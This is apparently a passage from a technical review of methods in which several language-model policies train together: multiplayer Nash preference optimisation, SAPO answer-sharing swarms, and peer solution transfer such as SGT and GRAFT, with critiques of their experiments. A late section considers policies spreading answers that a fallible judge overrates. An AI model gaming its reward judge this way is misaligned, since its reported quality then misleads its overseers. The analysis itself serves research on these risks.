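The exact update makes h equal to η(w_i(y) − w_i(y′)), so one could train the policy by minimising the squared difference between the two. Estimating the win rates would take many comparisons, though, and Wu and colleagues replace the target with a constant. Their loss is the average of

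(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2η))²

over preference pairs. (Expanding the square gives a constant of η/2 in the notation of the update, so η here seems to stand for the inverse of the earlier one.)

The policy in training writes both responses in each pair, and the judge marks the better one. The opponents affect the loss only through the probabilities they assign to these responses, as the reference does in DPO. The proof that the constant target is equivalent to the original one uses win rates against the current policy itself, and comparing a policy's own samples can't show how often it would beat a different opponent. In practice, the opponents therefore act as references. Wu and colleagues themselves classify DPO as a two-player game with the frozen reference as the opponent. Sparta, in which several models compete on the same prompts, does compare answers from different models.

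Wu and colleagues test two versions, both of which allow unequal weights on the opponents and can take the target from a reward model's scores. In the time-dependent version, TD-MNPO, the opponents are recent checkpoints of the same model. The heterogeneous version, HT-MNPO, trains separate policies together, each with its own reward model as judge, so only this version has separate policies that could drift apart.

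### The experiments

Both versions started from Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-following model with 9 billion parameters, and ran for three iterations on a training set of about 60,000 examples. The first iteration used the stored responses from the training set. In later iterations, the current policy wrote new responses to the prompts. The preferences came from reward models. TD-MNPO used ArmoRM, and the three policies in HT-MNPO used ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM.

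The baselines included DPO, SimPO, SPPO and INPO. SPPO and INPO train a policy against its own current version, and INPO also keeps the original model as a reference. GPT-5-mini judged the results on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions. The first two score columns show win rates in per cent, and the MT-Bench column shows a score out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
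|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.16 | 45.04 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| HT-MNPO, ArmoRM policy | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| HT-MNPO, Skywork policy | 56.01 | 50.34 | 7.40 |
| HT-MNPO, Athene policy | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

TD-MNPO beat all four baselines on every benchmark, most clearly on Arena-Hard. Over three runs, its lead over INPO was 1.0 points with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with an older GPT-4 model, so the size of the lead depends a good deal on the judge. The method also worked with Llama-3-8B, scoring 42.94 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.48 for INPO and 24.80 for the original model.

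Scores on general benchmarks changed little. The average over seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense rose from 70.28 for the original model to 71.08 for TD-MNPO. Wu and colleagues emphasise that TD-MNPO scored 3.33% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where every baseline scored zero, but 3.33% is only one problem out of thirty.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of players in TD-MNPO. AlpacaEval scores were 53.32 with one player, 54.34 with two, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four, which suggests that a second past checkpoint helps and a third adds little. But by their count INPO also has three players (the policy in training, its current version and the original model). The main TD-MNPO result uses three as well, so its lead over INPO must have another cause, such as which checkpoints it uses or how their weights were tuned. None of these results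 show whether separate policies drift apart, because the players are one model at different times.

In HT-MNPO, going from two policies to three raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.20 points for the ArmoRM policy, 1.76 for the Skywork policy and 3.93 for the Athene policy. A third policy also brings in a third reward model, so these gains could come from more varied preferences rather than more peers. The experiment also lacks the most useful control, three policies trained separately with the same three reward models. Without it, the Athene policy's high score may only mean that Athene's preferences resemble GPT-5-mini's. The results show that policies can train well with one another as references. But Wu and colleagues compare only the policies' benchmark scores, not the distance between their distributions, so it is unknown whether this kept them closer together.

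### A guarantee for the average, not the last policy

For policies with a common judge, Wu and colleagues show that the average of the policies over T rounds comes within an error of order 1/√T of a Nash equilibrium. Using this averaged policy would require storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each response, which makes it an output ensemble. The algorithm, however, returns only the last policy.

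The last policy can behave quite differently. Take a symmetric circle in which each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time, and let all the policies start out identical. The equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third. Each round changes KL(uniform ‖ π) by

log E_π[exp(η w(y))] − η/2.

The average of w under π is π's win rate against itself, which is 1/2, so by Jensen's inequality the change is positive unless π is uniform. The policy moves further from the equilibrium in every round and favours each answer in turn, but its average over many rounds can still be close to uniform. The policies remain identical throughout, so their closeness does not show that training has converged.

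Even the averaged guarantee needs far more rounds than the experiment ran. For policies that start out identical, Vojnović bounds the shortfall from a 50% win rate by M/(ηT) + η/8, where M is the negative log-probability of the least likely response at the start. With the best choice of η, this equals √(M/(2T)), which is informative only if T exceeds 2M. If some possible response has a log-probability of −500, T must exceed 1,000 rounds, and the experiment ran three. The bound covers every possible opponent, so the policies may perform much better in practice, but the theory doesn't explain the benchmark scores.

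Wu and colleagues give no convergence guarantee when the judges differ. Vojnović extends the averaged result to this case, with an additional error that depends on how much the policies disagree. His result applies to the policies' geometric mean, averaged over rounds, so it doesn't guarantee how any single policy behaves.

Vojnović also observes that the objective and the update in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* describe different procedures. The objective sets each policy against the others but penalises its KL divergence from a fixed reference. The update instead penalises divergence from the opponents' geometric mean, and the fixed reference is at most the starting point. These are two of his four combinations, in which the reference and the opponent can each be either fixed or an average of peers.

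When the judges differ, the stated objective and the update lead to different results. Suppose three judges prefer A to B 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, β = 0.1 (so η = 10), and every policy starts at 50/50. Under the stated objective, the policies choose A with probabilities of 73%, 50% and 38%, and stay there however long training continues. Under the update, the policies stay closer to one another but move together towards A, as they would with a shared geometric centre. After thirty iterations, all three choose A with a probability above 98%, including the one whose judge prefers B. Three iterations are too few for much of this movement to occur.

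## Pooling sampled answers among eight small models

When Wu and colleagues trained three policies with different judges, each policy learned only from its own answers. Training each policy on its peers' answers too couples the policies more directly. Researchers first tried this with agents that learn to play games. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained each agent on the other agents' play as well as its own, and argued that this can help even if the agents' rewards differ. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren found that sharing even a limited number of experiences was better than sharing none.

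In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models with an algorithm called Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO). A swarm is a network of computers, or nodes, that each train their own policy. The researchers work at Gensyn, which builds a platform for this kind of training.

### One round of SAPO

Each node has its own questions, and a program must be able to check the answers. A round has five steps:

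1. The node draws a batch of questions and samples several answers to each (eight in the experiments).
2. It sends some or all of the questions to the swarm, with the sampled answers, the correct answer and instructions for checking.
3. It looks through what its peers have sent and filters out what it doesn't want.
4. It mixes some of its own samples with some from the swarm. A sample here means a question with all eight answers to it.
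5. It scores these answers with its own reward function and updates its policy, using GRPO or a similar algorithm.

In the controlled experiment, the filter removed samples in which all eight answers received the same reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

Nodes share answers as plain text. Each node splits the text into its own model's tokens and computes their probability under its own policy, so the models can differ in size and design. SAPO then treats the answer as if the node's own policy had written it, with no correction for how improbable that is. GRPO still computes its baseline from the peer's eight answers, so a model learns which of them were better than the peer's average, even if its own answers are usually better than all of them.

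### The controlled experiment

Amico and colleagues trained eight Qwen2.5 models, each with 0.5 billion parameters, for 2,000 rounds. The questions came from ReasoningGYM, which generates new puzzles on demand and checks the answers. Every model received nine types of puzzle with equal probability, including arithmetic, conversion between number bases, propositional logic and calendar problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, with partial credit in a few cases. They used no KL penalty, because early tests had shown that training was more efficient without one, so no reference policy limited how far the models could change or drift apart.

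Every model trained on eight samples per round. Without sharing, it produced all eight itself. In the other three set-ups it produced six, four or two and took the rest from its peers. The last two columns of the table follow from this design. The final column is the average number of samples two models would have in common in a round without filtering. Filtering shrinks the pool, which increases the overlap.

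| Own and outside samples | Total reward | Gain over no sharing | New questions per round in the swarm | Samples in common, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 561.79 | | 64 | 0 |
| 6 and 2 | 854.43 | 52.1% | 48 | 0.7 |
| 4 and 4 | 1,093.31 | 94.6% | 32 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 6 | 945.87 | 68.4% | 16 | 3.9 |

An equal mix did best, and each model wrote only 32 answers per round, half as many as when it trained alone. The puzzles were always new, so the models could not earn these rewards by memorising answers.

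The totals are hard to interpret. They add up rewards over the whole of training, so a model that learns quickly gets a higher total than one that reaches the same level later, though peak rewards were also higher with four or six outside samples than with none. Each total seems to come from a single run. Amico and colleagues also don't specify whether the totals count only a model's own answers. If they include outside answers, the filter raises the totals directly by removing questions on which every answer scored zero.

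### Swings under heavy sharing

The more outside samples the models used, the more their rewards fluctuated. When six out of eight samples came from outside, average reward repeatedly rose steeply and fell back, while rewards for the models that trained alone were much steadier.

Amico and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong models may learn too much from the answers of weaker ones. And if every model takes a lot from the pool but contributes little, the quality of the pool declines. They ran no experiment to test either.

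A rough calculation makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 5% of the time. All eight of its answers will be wrong in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of samples, so about 34% are informative. If each model has two samples of its own, a model's seven peers contribute 14 samples, and on average fewer than five would pass the filter, but the model is supposed to draw six. If each model has four of its own, more than nine peer samples would pass on average, and the model needs only four.

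A third possibility is that the models had begun to move together. If eight models fluctuate independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the average fluctuates only about a third as much as each model does. If they train on much the same samples, they improve and worsen together, so the average can swing more even if no single model has become less stable. Under the heaviest sharing, two models had about half their samples in common. Some of the oscillation could therefore come from this coupling, but Amico and colleagues don't report how closely the models' rewards were correlated.

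### Did the peers help, or the filter?

The comparison between models that share answers and models that train alone changes two things at once. A sharing model learns from its peers' answers, and it can also select from a larger pool and discard uninformative samples. Amico and colleagues acknowledge that the models training alone had to use everything they generated.

At a success rate of 5%, a model on its own would have 2.7 informative samples out of eight. A model with four samples of its own and four filtered ones from outside would have 5.3, almost twice as many. This difference could explain much of the gain even if the peers' answers were no better than the model's own.

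A useful control would be a single model that generates extra questions and keeps only the informative ones. It would have to do all the extra generation itself, whereas a swarm divides that work among its members. The filter is therefore an advantage of sharing for someone who wants to train with less compute. But the experiment can't show whether a peer's answers teach a model something that more of its own answers would not.

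The models were also unusually well suited to sharing answers because they were the same size, came from the same family, and were given no separate roles by Amico and colleagues. If they started with identical weights, the first round of sharing was the same as drawing more samples from one policy. Peers' answers would become less like a model's own only as the policies drifted apart.

Uncorrected sharing has worked badly between models that differ from the start. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three pairs of models, and in each pair both models ended up less accurate than when they trained alone. Qwen3-4B, for example, averaged 58.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks with uncorrected sharing and 68.4% without sharing. Its partner was a further-trained version of the same model, so a common architecture did not prevent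 the loss. These results are consistent with those of Amico and colleagues, and suggest that the eight models benefited from being similar.

The reward signal also made sharing easier. All eight models used the same verifiers, so an answer got the same verdict for every model. If the reward had come from human preferences, the nodes would have had no correct answer to send with the question, and two of them could reasonably have scored the same response differently.

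### The open demonstration

Gensyn also tested SAPO on a public network, where thousands of volunteers trained various models on their own hardware. At the end of a round, a node could request an evaluation. A central judge then sent it a random ReasoningGYM question and checked its single answer with the usual verifier. Amico and colleagues used these results to compare models in the swarm with models of the same type trained in isolation.

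Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did better in the swarm than alone, and the difference was statistically significant after about 175 rounds, a count adjusted for how long each participant took part. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, which were stronger to begin with, did about equally well in the swarm and alone. Gensyn's summary, *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL*, is slightly more favourable, reporting "marginal gains" for stronger models.

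Amico and colleagues conclude that sharing helps "mid-capacity" models most, but they name only two models, too few to establish a pattern. They suspect that the stronger models would have gained more with better selection. Nodes in the demonstration picked outside samples at random without any filter, so many carried no useful signal.

Because there was no filter, selection can't explain the Qwen2.5 result, but learning from stronger peers might. The swarm contained several kinds of model, and if the weaker ones gained by training on the stronger ones' correct answers, we would expect Qwen2.5 to improve and Qwen3 to stay about the same. The volunteers also chose their own models and hardware, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

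Gensyn has a commercial interest in these results. The controlled experiment used its GenRL software, and the demonstration ran on its platform, so a replication by an outside group would be valuable. The platform has since changed. According to Gensyn's *How It Works*, a set of programming tasks called CodeZero replaced ReasoningGYM in November 2025, and a frozen model now predicts whether an answer is correct. A notice on the project's page, *RL Swarm*, states that no official swarms are currently running.

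### Why common answers can keep policies together

Amico and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the policies. They report the highest and lowest rewards among the eight models, but policies with equal rewards can still give very different answers. The closest they come to evidence of convergence is that the correct format spread through the swarm almost at once, so they dropped an early reward for it. That shows how fast a behaviour can spread, but the verifiers would eventually have pushed every model towards the same format.

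There is nevertheless a good theoretical reason to expect sharing to limit drift apart. Treat a policy as a table that holds an adjustable number, or logit, for every answer, with each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Ignoring clipping, one training step on a group of answers y₁, y₂, … with advantages a₁, a₂, … changes the logit of answer y by

η [ (sum of aᵢ over the answers equal to y) − π(y) · (sum of all aᵢ) ],

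where η is the step size. In GRPO the advantages within a group add up to zero, so the second term disappears. What is left doesn't depend on the policy. If two policies train on the same group and score it in the same way, their logits change by exactly the same amounts.

Suppose that A and B are both correct answers to a question and C is wrong. One policy samples A three times, B once and C four times. Correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, so A's logit rises by 3η and B's by η. An identical policy samples A once and B three times, so its logit for A rises by η and its logit for B by 3η. The verifier gives A and B the same reward, but the first policy now favours A and the second B. Each will tend to sample its favoured answer more often in later rounds, which reinforces the difference. According to Shenfeld and colleagues' result, copies trained on their own samples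 should reach the same policy under idealised conditions, but with only eight answers per question, chance can still separate them.

If the two policies pool their groups, both logits rise by 4η in both policies, and they remain identical.

Pooling therefore removes one cause of policies drifting apart, but it does not bring together policies that already differ. Their difference in log-odds stays the same, though their probabilities can converge if both move towards the same answer. For example, two policies that give an answer probabilities of 73% and 27% differ by 2 in log-odds. If pooled training adds 4 to each policy's log-odds, the probabilities become 99.3% and 95.3%. The effect would have been weaker in the experiment, because with an equal mix two models shared only about a fifth of their samples in any one round.

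In a real network, unlike in a table of probabilities, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. This may bring policies closer in ways unrelated to the question. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes work by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed its preference for a particular animal to another through training data that never mentioned the animal. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, a model that learns to imitate a peer with the same starting weights moves towards that peer. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the first small step near the common starting point and may not hold for a whole training run. The guarantee also concerns imitation, whereas SAPO imitates only the better answers and pushes the policy away from the worse ones.

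Liu, Ram and colleagues (*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, 2026) did find signs of stronger coupling when two different models pooled their answers. One model had lower entropy and the other had larger KL divergence. But they didn't measure the distance between the two policies either.

All of this assumes that the policies score the answers in the same way. SAPO lets each node use its own reward function, so the same answers can drive policies apart. Suppose two nodes share a pooled group with four copies of answer A and four of answer B, and one node's reward function slightly favours A while the other's slightly favours B. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so A has an advantage of 1 at the first node and −1 at the second, however slight the preferences are. The two policies then move in opposite directions by equal amounts. A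 KL penalty would limit how far they move, but pooling the answers would not change the gap between their exact solutions, which depends on their rewards and on β.

Different standards don't always conflict, though. Amico and colleagues mention a swarm of image generators in which some nodes rewarded only beauty and others only how well the picture matched its description. They report, without giving figures, that the trained models produced images that satisfied both criteria. An image can be both attractive and accurate, so each group could find images in the pool that were good by its own standard and learn the other group's strengths from them.

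## Choosing what to share: answers, scores or verified solutions

The nodes in SAPO exchanged whole answers, but policies can also learn from one another by sharing only the scores of their answers, or only a correct solution to a question their peers had failed. Liu and colleagues compare these options in a framework they call Mutual Reinforcement Learning. At each training step, all the policies receive the same questions and write their own answers. The policies keep separate weights and can have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A verifier marks every answer right or wrong, so the experiments involve no human preferences.

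The idea of models teaching one another during training is older. *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) trained groups of image classifiers that also learned to match one another's predictions. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) used a similar method, codistillation, to speed up training on many machines. In *Co-teaching* (2018), two networks selected training examples for each other to avoid learning from wrong labels.

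Codistillation directly limits how far models drift apart, because its loss penalises differences between their predictions, as *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) explains. Mutual Reinforcement Learning has no such penalty, so any closeness between its policies is a side effect of what they share.

### Three forms of sharing

Peer Rollout Pooling puts the answers of all the policies to a question into one pool. The learner, meaning the policy whose update is in question, then minimises

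L_pool = − average of w(y) · A(y) over every answer y in the pool.

The advantage A(y) follows the GRPO formula but uses the rewards of the whole pool, so it compares the learner with its peers. The weight w(y) allows for the fact that a different policy may have written the answer. (Clipping and a small KL penalty apply here too.)

Suppose the learner gets one answer in five right and its peer gets four in five. In the learner's own group, the correct answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. In the pool, where half the answers are correct, the advantages become 1 and −1.

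Cross-Policy GRPO Advantage Sharing, or XGRPO, shares only the rewards. Its loss has the same form, but the average covers only the learner's own answers:

L_scores = − average of w(y) · A_mix(y) over the learner's answers.

A_mix combines the ordinary advantage with one based on all the policies' rewards, with a factor of 0.2 on the shared part. If the learner fails every attempt but a peer succeeds, XGRPO gives the failed answers negative advantages, where GRPO would give them zero. This moves the learner away from those answers but gives it no information about what the peer wrote.

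Success-Gated Transfer (SGT) passes on a single correct answer, and only when the learner has none. The loss is

L = L_GRPO − λ · g · log π(y*|x).

Here g is 1 if all of the learner's answers are wrong and at least one peer's answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The solution y* is a correct peer answer picked at random, and λ is 0.1. The extra term makes the learner more likely to write that solution, while GRPO continues as usual on the learner's own answers.

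If each policy writes K answers, and the learner and its one peer succeed with probabilities p and q, the extra term applies with probability

(1 − p)^K · [1 − (1 − q)^K].

Suppose the learner's success rate is p = 5%, another policy's is q = 20%, and each samples five answers. The chance that the learner fails every time while the other policy finds at least one correct solution is 52%. This falls to 2% once the learner's success rate reaches 50%, so help becomes rare as the learner improves.

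### What a peer's answer is worth

Pooling uses the importance weight w(y) = π(y)/μ(y), where π(y) is the answer's probability under the learner and μ(y) is its probability under the peer that generated it. If the peer gives an answer 50% of the time and the learner gives it 5% of the time, each copy from the peer has a weight of 0.1. The weighted average over the peer's answers then equals, in expectation, the average over the learner's own answers, provided the peer can produce every answer the learner can.

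The cost is noise. If the learner often gives an answer that the peer rarely does, a few copies carry enormous weights and dominate the average. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the weighted update is at most a constant times

1 + χ²(π ‖ μ) = Σ_y π(y)²/μ(y).

The constant depends on the largest possible advantage and gradient. The chi-squared divergence χ² also measures the distance between distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

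Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and the learner favours A as strongly as the peer favours B. The table shows how the factor grows as the two policies move apart. The last column divides 100 by the factor, a common rule of thumb for estimating how many of the learner's own answers would be as informative as 100 of the peer's.

| Probability of A under learner and peer | 1 + χ² | Value of 100 peer answers |
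|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.17 | 86 |
| 80% and 20% | 3.25 | 31 |
| 90% and 10% | 8.11 | 12 |
| 98.3% and 1.7% | 56.7 | 2 |

The second and last rows show the two groups from the first section at β = 1 and β = 0.1, respectively. At β = 0.1, the policies have drifted so far apart that a hundred shared answers are worth about two. Long answers make this worse because the factors for each token multiply together. If each of 500 tokens contributed a factor of 1.01, independently of the others, the overall factor would be about 145.

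Clipping the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 limits the variance, but the clipped weights no longer correct for the difference between the policies. In the last row, clipping changes the weight for A from 57.7 to 1.2 and the weight for B from 0.017 to 0.8, so the learner trains on the peer's answers almost as if they were its own.

Ignoring the weights altogether can make a policy worse. Liu and colleagues construct a question with one right answer, A, and two wrong ones, B and C. Suppose the learner gives A, B and C with probabilities of 33%, 63% and 4%, and the peer with 4%, 4% and 92%. If the learner trains on the peer's answers without weights and compares their rewards with its own average reward, it mostly learns to avoid C, which it hardly ever gives anyway. B gains most of the probability taken from C and also takes some from A, so the right answer becomes less likely.

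However, this example depends on the baseline. Peer Rollout Pooling measures rewards against the pool's average, so the advantages add up to zero. By the same logit calculation as for SAPO, A would gain and B and C would lose. If unweighted pooling fails in practice, the cause is more likely to be how training on one text changes the probabilities of others in a real network.

### Passing answers between different tokenizers

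Models may split the same word into different tokens. For example, one may split "algorithm" into "al", "go" and "rithm", and another into "alg" and "orithm". Policies therefore exchange answers as plain text, as in SAPO, and the learner splits them into its own tokens. SGT needs only this text exchange. XGRPO sends only numbers, so tokenizer differences don't affect it.

Importance weights are harder, because the peer's log-probabilities are for tokens that the learner doesn't have. Liu and colleagues add up the peer's log-probabilities within each word and divide the total equally among the learner's tokens for that word. If the peer's three tokens for "algorithm" have log-probabilities of −0.5, −0.1 and −0.3, the total is −0.9, and each of the learner's two tokens gets −0.45. This preserves each word's total but loses the information about which parts of the word the peer found less likely.

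In Chinese and other scripts without spaces, this rule can treat a whole sentence as one word. In tests on such text, the relative error was over 120%, and treating each character as a word reduced it to below 1%.

Even an accurate conversion doesn't make the answers suitable for the learner. About 11% of the weights for whole answers fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 70% between Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which come from different developers. Clipping would therefore replace the calculated weight for most answers in the second pair.

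Other methods avoid matching tokens. Zhang and colleagues compare each model's average log-probability per token, computed with its own tokenizer. They found that Qwen and Llama differed by only about 4% in the number of tokens they needed for the same mathematical solutions. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison but calls the result a compatibility score, because it isn't an exact ratio of probabilities when the tokenizers differ.

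### The comparison on MATH

Liu and colleagues trained two models together on MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B specialises in mathematics, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base is a general model. Each generated five answers per question and trained for fifteen passes through the data.

SGT did best, raising accuracy over the untrained model by 17.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math and 25.3 points for Qwen3, compared with 16.9 and 21.5 for ordinary GRPO. XGRPO matched GRPO or was slightly ahead for most of training.

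Pooling answers reduced the average accuracy of the two models, mainly because it hurt the weaker one, Qwen3. Pooling did far worse without importance weights. Qwen2.5-Math ended at 58% instead of 69%, and Qwen3 reached about 54% before falling to 46%.

The table compares each form with separate GRPO training. Its cost row gives the extra tokens the models must process, as a multiple of the tokens in the answers they have already written.

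| | Pooled answers | Pooled scores | Verified solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Peer Rollout Pooling | XGRPO | SGT |
| Extra cost | 1 | 0 | 0.0065 |
| Entropy | Lower for the stronger model | Almost unchanged | Similar or slightly higher |
| KL divergence | Larger for the weaker model | Almost unchanged | Similarly low |
| Accuracy on MATH | Lower on average | Similar or slightly higher | 1.0 and 3.8 points higher |

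Pooling requires a lot of computation because the learner has to calculate the probability of every peer answer, although this usually takes less time than generating the answers. SGT requires little because it is rarely active. In a sample of 256 questions, it supplied a solution to Qwen2.5-Math on nine and to Qwen3 on seven.

Each curve comes from a single training run, so the one-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math could easily be chance. The 3.8-point gain for Qwen3 is more convincing but also needs repeating. It is surprising that help on about 3% of questions should matter so much. One possible reason is that GRPO alone learns nothing from those questions.

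Three control experiments test parts of this account:

- Adding random noise to GRPO's baseline slowed learning and lowered accuracy, so XGRPO's small gains don't come merely from disturbing the baseline.
- Training each model on the other's correct answers after separate GRPO training left them 8.1 and 6.9 points below GRPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that solutions help only when they arrive during training and in response to failure. But the control changed both of these at once, and it also used a much higher learning rate and updated only a small set of added weights.
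- The learner found a peer's solution more probable when it belonged to the question at hand than when it belonged to a different question. Almost any competent model would show this, so it is weak evidence about what the learner gains from the solution.

None of them gives the learner a correct solution from its own extra attempts. As with SAPO, that comparison would show whether the help has to come from a peer.

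### Other models and an outside test

Liu and colleagues tested SGT on four other groups of models with up to 4 billion parameters. One group had three Qwen models, one had four, one paired Llama with Ministral, and one paired Phi-4-mini with Qwen3-4B. They trained for 50 steps on a mixture of MATH and six sets of questions about science and everyday situations. In the two all-Qwen groups, SGT matched or beat GRPO on most tasks. The Phi and Qwen pair gained 2 to 3 points on two of the sets, and the Llama and Ministral pair gained 10 to 30 points on several.

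The largest gains may simply reflect models learning the answer format. The verifier accepted an answer only if it appeared in a box in exactly the expected form, and several models scored poorly before training for this reason. A model that copies a peer's accepted answer learns this format as well as the reasoning. The new questions were also multiple-choice or yes/no. A model that guesses randomly among four options gets at least one of five answers right 76% of the time, so a "verified" solution may contain no sound reasoning.

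XGRPO made little difference on three of these groups, where its average accuracy on MATH followed that of GRPO closely.

Jang and colleagues independently tested SGT on three pairs formed from SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and OctoThinker-3B. Each model appeared in two pairs, giving six results, each averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. SGT's accuracy ranged from 0.53 points below GRPO's to 2.28 points above it, with a mean gain of about 0.6. Doubling the number of answers each model generated for itself raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points. SGT remains attractive because it requires almost nothing extra when training is already under way, but on this evidence its benefit is modest and unreliable.

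Their own method, GRAFT, selects questions in nearly the same way but shares more. If all of the learner's answers are wrong and only some of the peer's are, GRAFT replaces the learner's whole group of answers with the peer's, including the wrong ones, and takes the advantages from the peer's group. It drops any answer with a compatibility score of 0.8 or less and gives the others a weight of at most 1. It also keeps sharing roughly equal in both directions and trains on the learner's own answers first.

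GRAFT beat GRPO in all six cases, by 2.1 points on average. When SmolLM3 was paired with Qwen3, removing the compatibility weights lowered SmolLM3's score by 8.4 points and Qwen3's by 2.5. Sharing only correct answers lowered their scores by 7.8 and 3.9 points. So the peer's mistakes were useful too, at least with this kind of update, and it mattered a great deal whether the learner could plausibly have written the answers.

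The results for pooling with corrections conflict. Zhang and colleagues' HACPO adjusts for differences between the models in ability and in the probabilities they assign to answers. For example, if the peer is right twice as often as the learner, its rewards count half as much in the learner's baseline, but its answers have twice the weight in the update. HACPO also gives less weight to answers to which the learner assigns low probability. In their main experiments, it beat a single model with twice as many answers by 3.6 points on average. Over five random seeds, it also beat ordinary single-model training by about 3 points. But when Jang and colleagues ran HACPO, it did worse than GRPO in five of six cases, by up to 4.2 points. Both teams were comparing their own method with a rival's, and the best settings for HACPO depend on the pair of models, so poor tuning could explain some of the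 gap.

These studies show two opposing effects of distance between policies. Peers are useful because they solve different questions. In Jang and colleagues' tests, SmolLM3 solved 48% of the questions on which Qwen3 failed all eight attempts, and Qwen3 solved 19% of those on which SmolLM3 failed. But the peer's text must also be reasonably probable under the learner. As policies drift apart, a peer may solve more of the questions the learner fails, while more of its answers become too improbable for the learner to use.

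### Which forms keep policies together

None of these studies tracked the distance between policies during training. Judging by the update rules, unweighted pooling should keep the gap between two policies' log-odds constant, for the same reason as in SAPO.

Under XGRPO, each policy still trains only on its own answers. If two policies reach the right answer by different methods, each reinforces its own method and they drift further apart, as under ordinary GRPO. SGT adds nothing in this case, because neither policy has failed.

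Exact importance weights would stop pooling from holding the policies together. They make the expected update the same as if the learner had generated all the answers itself, so the peer's answers serve only as additional samples. Clipping restores some of the pull between the policies because it keeps the weights from becoming very small. A more accurate correction therefore makes pooling less effective at limiting drift.

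SGT can bring policies closer together on questions that one of them fails. Liu and colleagues show that, on those questions, its extra term reduces the KL divergence of the learner from the distribution of its peers' correct answers. This effect stops once the learner succeeds often enough. Policies trained this way should come to solve more of the same questions, but they may continue to drift apart in how they solve them.

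Repeatedly measuring the average log-probability that each policy gives to the other's correct answers during training would test this. Liu and colleagues report such values for the solutions that SGT selected. They were −0.32 and −0.23 per token for the two smaller Qwen models, and −0.55 and −0.80 for Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B. The second pair was further apart, as expected, but a single value for each model can't show whether training changed the distance.

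Better accuracy doesn't seem to require policies to influence each other in both directions. Jang and colleagues replaced the live peer with answers stored from its earlier, separate training and still gained 1.8 points on average, compared with 2.1 with the live peer. Codistillation also works almost as well with out-of-date predictions from the peers, according to the survey *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (2020). A trainer who wants only better accuracy can therefore reuse old answers, but keeping policies close would probably require them to keep exchanging new ones, because a stored answer reflects only the peer's earlier behaviour.

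### If a fallible judge replaced the verifier

All of these experiments used answers that a program could check, so we can only infer what would happen with a judge of human preferences, such as a reward model.

SGT would be especially vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because it shares answers that a peer has found and the learner has not. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, independently of one another. On a question that neither of two policies can answer well, the judge would reject all five of the learner's answers with probability 77% and accept at least one of the peer's five with probability 23%, so SGT would share a bad answer 17.5% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' sample, both Qwen models failed every attempt on 61 of 256 questions. If those were the unanswerable ones, SGT would share bad answers for about 4% of all questions. It shared correct answers for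 roughly 3%, so more than half of the shared answers would be wrong.

Ordinary GRPO would also reward these mistakes, but only in the policy that made them. Sharing would spread them to other policies, and could do so repeatedly if one policy found a style that the judge consistently overrates. The policies might then grow closer while getting worse, and their agreement would no longer indicate that an answer was right. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a related problem in which a policy and a language-model judge from the same family can drift together until the reward is uninformative. The only remedy it identifies is using judges from different families, which it considers brittle. Another possible safeguard is to have two reward models check each other's data.

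XGRPO would spread mistakes less directly, since the policies don't share text. But if the judge scored long answers too highly, for example, one policy's long answers would raise the shared baseline. The other policies' concise answers would then get lower advantages, even when they were just as good.

When policies serve different users, an answer that one group likes may be a failure for another, so the learner's own judge would have to score each peer answer before the learner trained on it. SGT also needs a boundary between success and failure, which a preference judge doesn't naturally supply because it only picks the better of two answers. It would be more natural to pair the peer's answer with the learner's own, let the learner's judge choose between them, and train on the resulting preference pair.

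## Models that compete, judge and learn from the same preference pairs

A preference pair can contain answers from two different policies, and any number of policies can train on it. *Sparta Alignment* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to train a pool of models. The models compete in pairs, the rest of the pool judges, and every model learns from the results. The preferences come entirely from the models, without human labels, a verifier or a separate reward model.

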